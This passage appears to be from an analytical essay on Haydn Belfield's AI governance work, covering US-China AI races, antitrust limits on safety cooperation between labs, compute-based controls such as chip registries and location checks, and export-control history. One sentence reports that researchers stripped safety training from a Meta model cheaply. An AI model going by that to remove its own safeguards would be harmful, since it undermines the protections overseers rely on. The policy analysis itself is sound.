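Chinese companies pass it too. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that China's AI capital spending will double in 2026 to $139 billion, which is 15 to 20% of the American level but over 0.6% of China's GDP. So the amount of spending no longer shows who is sprinting, and its purpose matters more.

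The Chinese government seems mainly interested in putting AI to use. According to VandeHei (2026) in *Inside China's mind on AI*, it plans to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, and Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes companies competing on things other than AGI, with exceptions such as the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba. Most Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops*. This openness is close to the opposite of Belfield's warning sign, which was researchers going quiet.

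Money is also a constraint. According to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), Chinese AI labs' revenue covers less than 8% of this year's spending, and Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects finance to be a bigger long-run obstacle than American chip controls. DeepSeek's founder said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (Stan, *China's AI financing gap*, 2026).

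There is also contrary evidence, most of it recent. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow 2026) described Chinese developers pursuing AI that improves itself. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* warns against assuming that all Chinese work has near-term economic aims. By November the company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs 2026). Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies now take human-level AI seriously, but not yet AI far beyond it. In November the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown.

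This suggests that some Chinese companies want AGI but that the Chinese state is not running a Manhattan Project to get it. On present evidence, an American national sprint justified by a supposed Chinese one would fail Belfield's test.

That does not settle whether America should worry. The essay says there is an "AGI gap" if the rival has more than a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, but then treats the absence of a rival sprint as showing that there is no gap. A country six months behind could easily have a 10% chance without sprinting, especially if the leader paused. Someone who fears that outcome needs to know how to keep a lead safely, which the two historical cases do not show.

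A mistaken race can also become a real one. As Verity Harding, former head of public policy at Google DeepMind, told Khalili (2026) in *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, "By believing it to be true, you make it true". Harding thinks some people sincerely believe that democracies must hold the technology, while others use China as a bogeyman to avoid regulation. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) gives examples of companies citing the race when they ask for energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. In the missile case, too, the loudest warnings came from the military service that stood to gain.

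### Races between companies

The American companies are certainly racing each other. OpenAI knows without any spying that Anthropic is competing with it, and would not slow down if it learned that China was not racing. The remedy for a race like this has to be some form of cooperation, which may be illegal.

Belfield had already worked on this problem with Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examines fourteen ways AI companies might cooperate on safety and tests them against EU law. Article 101(1) of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. It also applies to foreign companies that do business in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. Even without a fine, uncertainty about the law could deter companies from cooperating.

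Two of the fourteen are meant for a time when AI is much more advanced. Under the Assist Clause, which OpenAI adopted in its charter, a company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI, and to help it instead. Under the Windfall Clause, a company promises to give away a large share of any extreme profits. The others are for use now and include sharing information, setting common standards and monitoring each other. Competition authorities have reasons to look closely at these too, because companies that tell each other their release plans are close to agreeing how hard to compete, and an expensive safety standard can keep smaller firms out.

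Hua and Belfield offer two kinds of remedy. Companies can design an agreement so that it does not restrict competition, or rely on the exemption in Article 101(3). To qualify, an agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only the restrictions it needs, and leave real competition in place. Sharing reports of accidents could plausibly meet these conditions. The Assist Clause is much harder to justify on these grounds, because its purpose is to take a leading competitor out of the market and its benefit is avoiding a catastrophe.

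Hua and Belfield are fairly optimistic that careful drafting can solve most of these problems. They think cooperation is feasible because the public wants safe AI and some cooperation benefits everyone who takes part, but they do not examine whether companies have enough incentive to cooperate. AI labs still fear that working together will attract scrutiny from the American competition authorities, according to Lawfare, and Anthropic has asked for clearer rules. The Mercatus Center points to a 1993 American law that protects some joint research, and says the case for leniency is stronger before a product reaches the market and when the partners do not restrain later competition more than necessary. Joint safety testing fits that description quite well, but an agreement to delay releases does not, even though it would do more to slow a race.

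## Computing power as a means of control

A government that controls something all AI companies have to buy can slow them down without their agreement. Belfield thinks advanced chips give governments this control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for using it. Belfield is third of the paper's nineteen authors and one of three corresponding authors, so it is a much better guide to his views than the malicious use report, although the authors disagree about which of its ideas should be adopted.

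### Why chips are easier to control than code

Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset once it is public, as the American government found when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. A chip, however, can do only a limited amount of work at a time, and whoever holds it can stop other people from using it, which Sastry and colleagues call excludability.

Large collections of chips are also detectable. Frontier developers need thousands of them, in buildings the size of several football fields with enough electricity for tens of thousands of homes. In 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the same size class as the kind used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Compute is also quantifiable, because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for researchers' talent.

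Finally, very few companies make these chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip.

These advantages have limits. A state could put a data centre underground, and satellite photographs do not show whether a data centre is training a model or hosting websites. Training is still the best stage to intervene, because a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and a thief can copy it and run it almost anywhere.

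Sastry and colleagues describe three uses for this control:

- **Visibility** means knowing who is building what. Cloud providers could report very large jobs, and an international registry could record who owns each AI chip.
- **Allocation** means influencing who gets compute. Governments already subsidise it for academics and restrict exports. More radically, a "compute reserve" could buy most of the newest chips and release them gradually.
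- **Enforcement** means stopping forbidden uses. Chipmakers could limit the connections between chips so that nobody could join thousands into a cluster, or build in a licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. Several parties could also hold keys to a training run, as they do for some nuclear weapons.

The authors call the technical forms of enforcement highly speculative, and warn that hackers could exploit a remote off switch. Monitoring could expose trade secrets and people's private activities. They also cite the critics Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard on the danger that control over compute could entrench authoritarian governments or help powerful companies capture their regulators. They would therefore exempt consumer devices and confine the rules to industrial-scale AI.

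That protects privacy but fails to cover some dangerous systems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. Researchers also removed the safety training from one of Meta's models with one chip and $200.

### Earlier proposals and BritGPT

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Belfield, Brundage, Avin and many others had a gentler purpose for some of these tools: helping AI companies prove what they claim about themselves. They wanted AI chips to have security features like the "secure enclave" that protects face data on an iPhone. Such features might guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip.

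They also asked at least one lab to account in detail for the compute used in a single project. An auditor who knew that a company had far more compute than it had reported using could ask what the rest was for. By 2024, Belfield was proposing similar tools to catch companies that did not want to be open.

In *Great British Cloud and BritGPT*, a 2023 briefing for the group Labour for the Long Term, Belfield also proposed that his own party, Labour, pledge £11 billion for a British cloud and a home-grown language model. The proposal was connected to his research, since public investment in compute is a form of allocation.

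Labour won the next election, and the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises up to £2 billion of public money. That is less than a fifth of Belfield's figure, though the two sums may cover different things. According to the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), national AI capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations a second) between 2024 and 2025, and the target for 2030 is 420. At 30% of their top speed, the machines available in 2025 would together need about six months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run at which Belfield wants regulation to begin.

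### Four institutions

Belfield turned the general case into a plan in his paper on an IAEA for AI, dated September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. He proposes four institutions, all of which would reward participants with access to advanced chips.

Domestically, a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP would trigger regulation. Belfield concedes that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training, when someone may already have stolen the model. A threshold also spares small firms, since renting that much compute in early 2024 would have cost about $520 million at the prices and efficiency that Sastry and colleagues assumed. Companies would at first notify the government of such runs, then submit risk assessments, and perhaps eventually need permission for them. Regulators could also hold back a finished model until independent tests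 showed that it was acceptably safe.

An International AI Agency would align these national rules, monitor compliance and help other countries share the benefits. Critics object that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software. Belfield replies that training AI is very tangible, since the largest run could use five gigawatts of power by 2030. Others object that states do not agree about the danger, and he hopes that tests of new models will supply the evidence they need to agree.

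Membership is a harder problem. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, whereas the Soviet Union belonged to the IAEA from the start. Such an agency could keep allies from undercutting each other on safety, but it could not inspect China, the rival they fear most.

Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would penalize states that failed to meet the agency's standards by refusing to sell them large quantities of advanced chips, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts exports of nuclear material. Reports from six companies would be enough to start a registry of chips.

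Inspectors could check the location of later chips by sending a coded challenge and timing the answer, since a signal takes longer to reach a chip that is further away. A chip diverted from Europe to China would answer tens of milliseconds late, because light takes about 25 milliseconds to travel 7,500 kilometres. That delay is thousands of times longer than the few microseconds Belfield gives, so the method is easier than he suggests. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists attacks and open problems for location checks and three other on-chip mechanisms.

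Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and could seem as unfair as the nuclear treaty, which divides the world into countries that may have a dangerous technology and countries that may not. He answers that export controls already create this division, and that his proposal would at least let a country earn access.

The fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies would train frontier models together, potentially up to AGI. Belfield bases the idea on the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help pay for, and which is notorious for delays and overspending. The partnership would begin with a pilot and might eventually become the only buyer of the newest chips. Private developers could then join it, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models.

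Belfield ranks this project against private and national ones on seven properties, where 1 is best:

| Property | Allied | Private | National |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Feasible | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Secure | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Legitimate | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Safe | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Peaceful | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Non-adversarial | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Not prone to misuse | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Sum of ranks** | **10** | **16** | **16** |

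The sums are not Belfield's, and they are only illustrative, because ranks do not show how far apart the options are. With equal weights, the allied project wins easily. But it ranks last on feasibility, and it loses to the private project if feasibility counts more than four times as much as each of the other properties.

The result also depends on which properties are counted. Each project has the same rank on "non-adversarial", "peaceful" and "not prone to misuse", so the allied project may get credit three times for much the same merit. If those properties are combined into one, all three projects tie when feasibility has three times the weight of each of the other properties.

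It may also be wrong to add feasibility to a project's other advantages. A project can make people safer only if it happens, so someone who gives the allied project a one-in-ten chance of happening should discount all its other advantages.

### The allied project and the 2022 warning

In *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield thought a mistaken sprint would most likely be an American project, perhaps with close allies, started out of fear of China. Two years later he was exploring the merits of an American project with close allies.

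There is a good case that the two conflict. Belfield compares the cost of the allied project's largest cluster with the $400 billion he gives for developing the F-35. Spread over five years, $400 billion would be $80 billion a year, close to the $84 billion he gave earlier as the cost of an AGI sprint. One of the project's main attractions is a clear lead over China, yet none of its five phases includes a check on whether China is sprinting.

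Belfield repeats his warning about secrecy and suggests a culture of debate "like 1950s RAND" as a safeguard. That is an odd choice, because RAND was his own example of clever people who debated fiercely without questioning the secret estimates that misled them.

The argument that they are compatible is that if Western companies or governments are going to build these systems anyway, the choice is who builds them and how. Belfield argues that a coalition with a secure lead would have more time to test its models. Allies could restrain Washington by threatening to withdraw, and would make a surprise attack harder to plan in secret. He had already accepted that not every sprint is a mistake.

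This defence depends on allies having real influence, and Belfield expects them to have little. The American government would make the final decisions, and American security agencies would guard clusters on American soil. The allies could leave, but he doubts that those in East Asia could manage without American protection.

A lead also puts more pressure on whoever is behind. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang criticise the idea of an American Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance. China would have similar reasons to sabotage an allied project.

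Belfield recognises this danger. He writes that a rival who cannot win has to accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten escalation. The last phase of his plan is meant to make agreement more attractive. China could not join the partnership because of the risk of espionage, but the partnership could tell it when large training runs would happen, share edited safety results and perhaps allow inspections. Belfield adds that a government paying for such a large joint project would struggle to hide a second one of similar size.

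That would reassure China about secret projects, but China would still have to worry about the public one. The order of the phases makes this worse, because agreements come after the partnership has absorbed its competitors and while China is still cut off from the best chips. Beijing would therefore have years to start its own sprint. The plan would fit the 2022 warning much better if talks with China came first.

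Sastry and colleagues had been more open to this seven months earlier. They pointed out that rivals cooperate on the International Space Station and thought countries might build trust in a shared AI project by raising their investments step by step. Belfield's later paper calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable".

### How the assumptions have held up

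Both 2024 papers treat President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as a foundation for regulation. The order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The same threshold is still used elsewhere, including in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a tenth of that, so the thresholds were never as similar as Belfield suggested.

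Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for thresholds like these to work well. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released that December, supports this view. Its published size and amount of training data imply that training used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the American threshold, yet it rivalled OpenAI's GPT-4o.

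Algorithms also keep improving. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate has held, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP when Belfield wrote his paper now takes about 10²⁵.

Sastry and colleagues anticipated this objection and reply that the companies with the most chips benefit from better algorithms too, so the most capable models will stay expensive and easy to find. This is a good defence of rules for the frontier, but it is much weaker if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Developers now also improve results by using more compute to let models reason for longer before they answer, and a training threshold does not count that compute.

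The argument for bringing in allies to share costs has weakened for a different reason, which is how much the largest American companies already plan to spend in 2026. Belfield had thought that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on one cluster would be "betting the company".

Belfield was right that chip export controls would last, but he expected them to grow steadily stronger. The Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025 and partly reversed itself three months later, as Becher describes in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. That December, Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for a 25% fee. According to Tom's Hardware, the H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls.

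In January the Commerce Department moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). The department's export control bureau required Chinese buyers to screen their customers (BIS, 2026). The United States was therefore using access to chips as a bargaining tool, as Belfield had hoped, but it sought money and customer checks rather than oversight of frontier AI.

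China was also less eager for the chips than his plan assumes. By 24 February Nvidia had sold it no H200s, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). CSIS's *Export Controls* attributes the lack of sales to restrictions by both the US and Chinese governments. If Beijing will turn down good chips to protect its own industry, offering it access to them is unlikely to make it accept foreign inspectors.

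Chinese companies still want the hardware. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how those that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in other countries. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. Exporters will need licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026).

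Lawmakers are also asking whether officials mishandled an investigation into diverted chips that involved Nvidia, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports. Sastry and colleagues already wanted cloud providers to identify their customers, because knowing where chips are does not reveal who is using them.

How long the United States keeps its hold depends on China's ability to make its own chips. CSIS criticises the controls for speeding up China's drive for self-sufficiency. The investor Matt Clifford similarly wrote that chokepoints "hurt, but they don't last forever" in an issue of his newsletter, Thoughts in Between, that also praised Belfield's essay on races.

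Chinese production seems limited for now. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post and therefore weak evidence, estimates that China can make enough advanced memory for at most 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2026. Belfield expects a single frontier cluster to need the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100s by about 2028. Yet Chinese models are only about half a year behind the best American ones. Four years of export controls have left Chinese developers short of chips but have not given the United States the clear lead that the allied project depends on.
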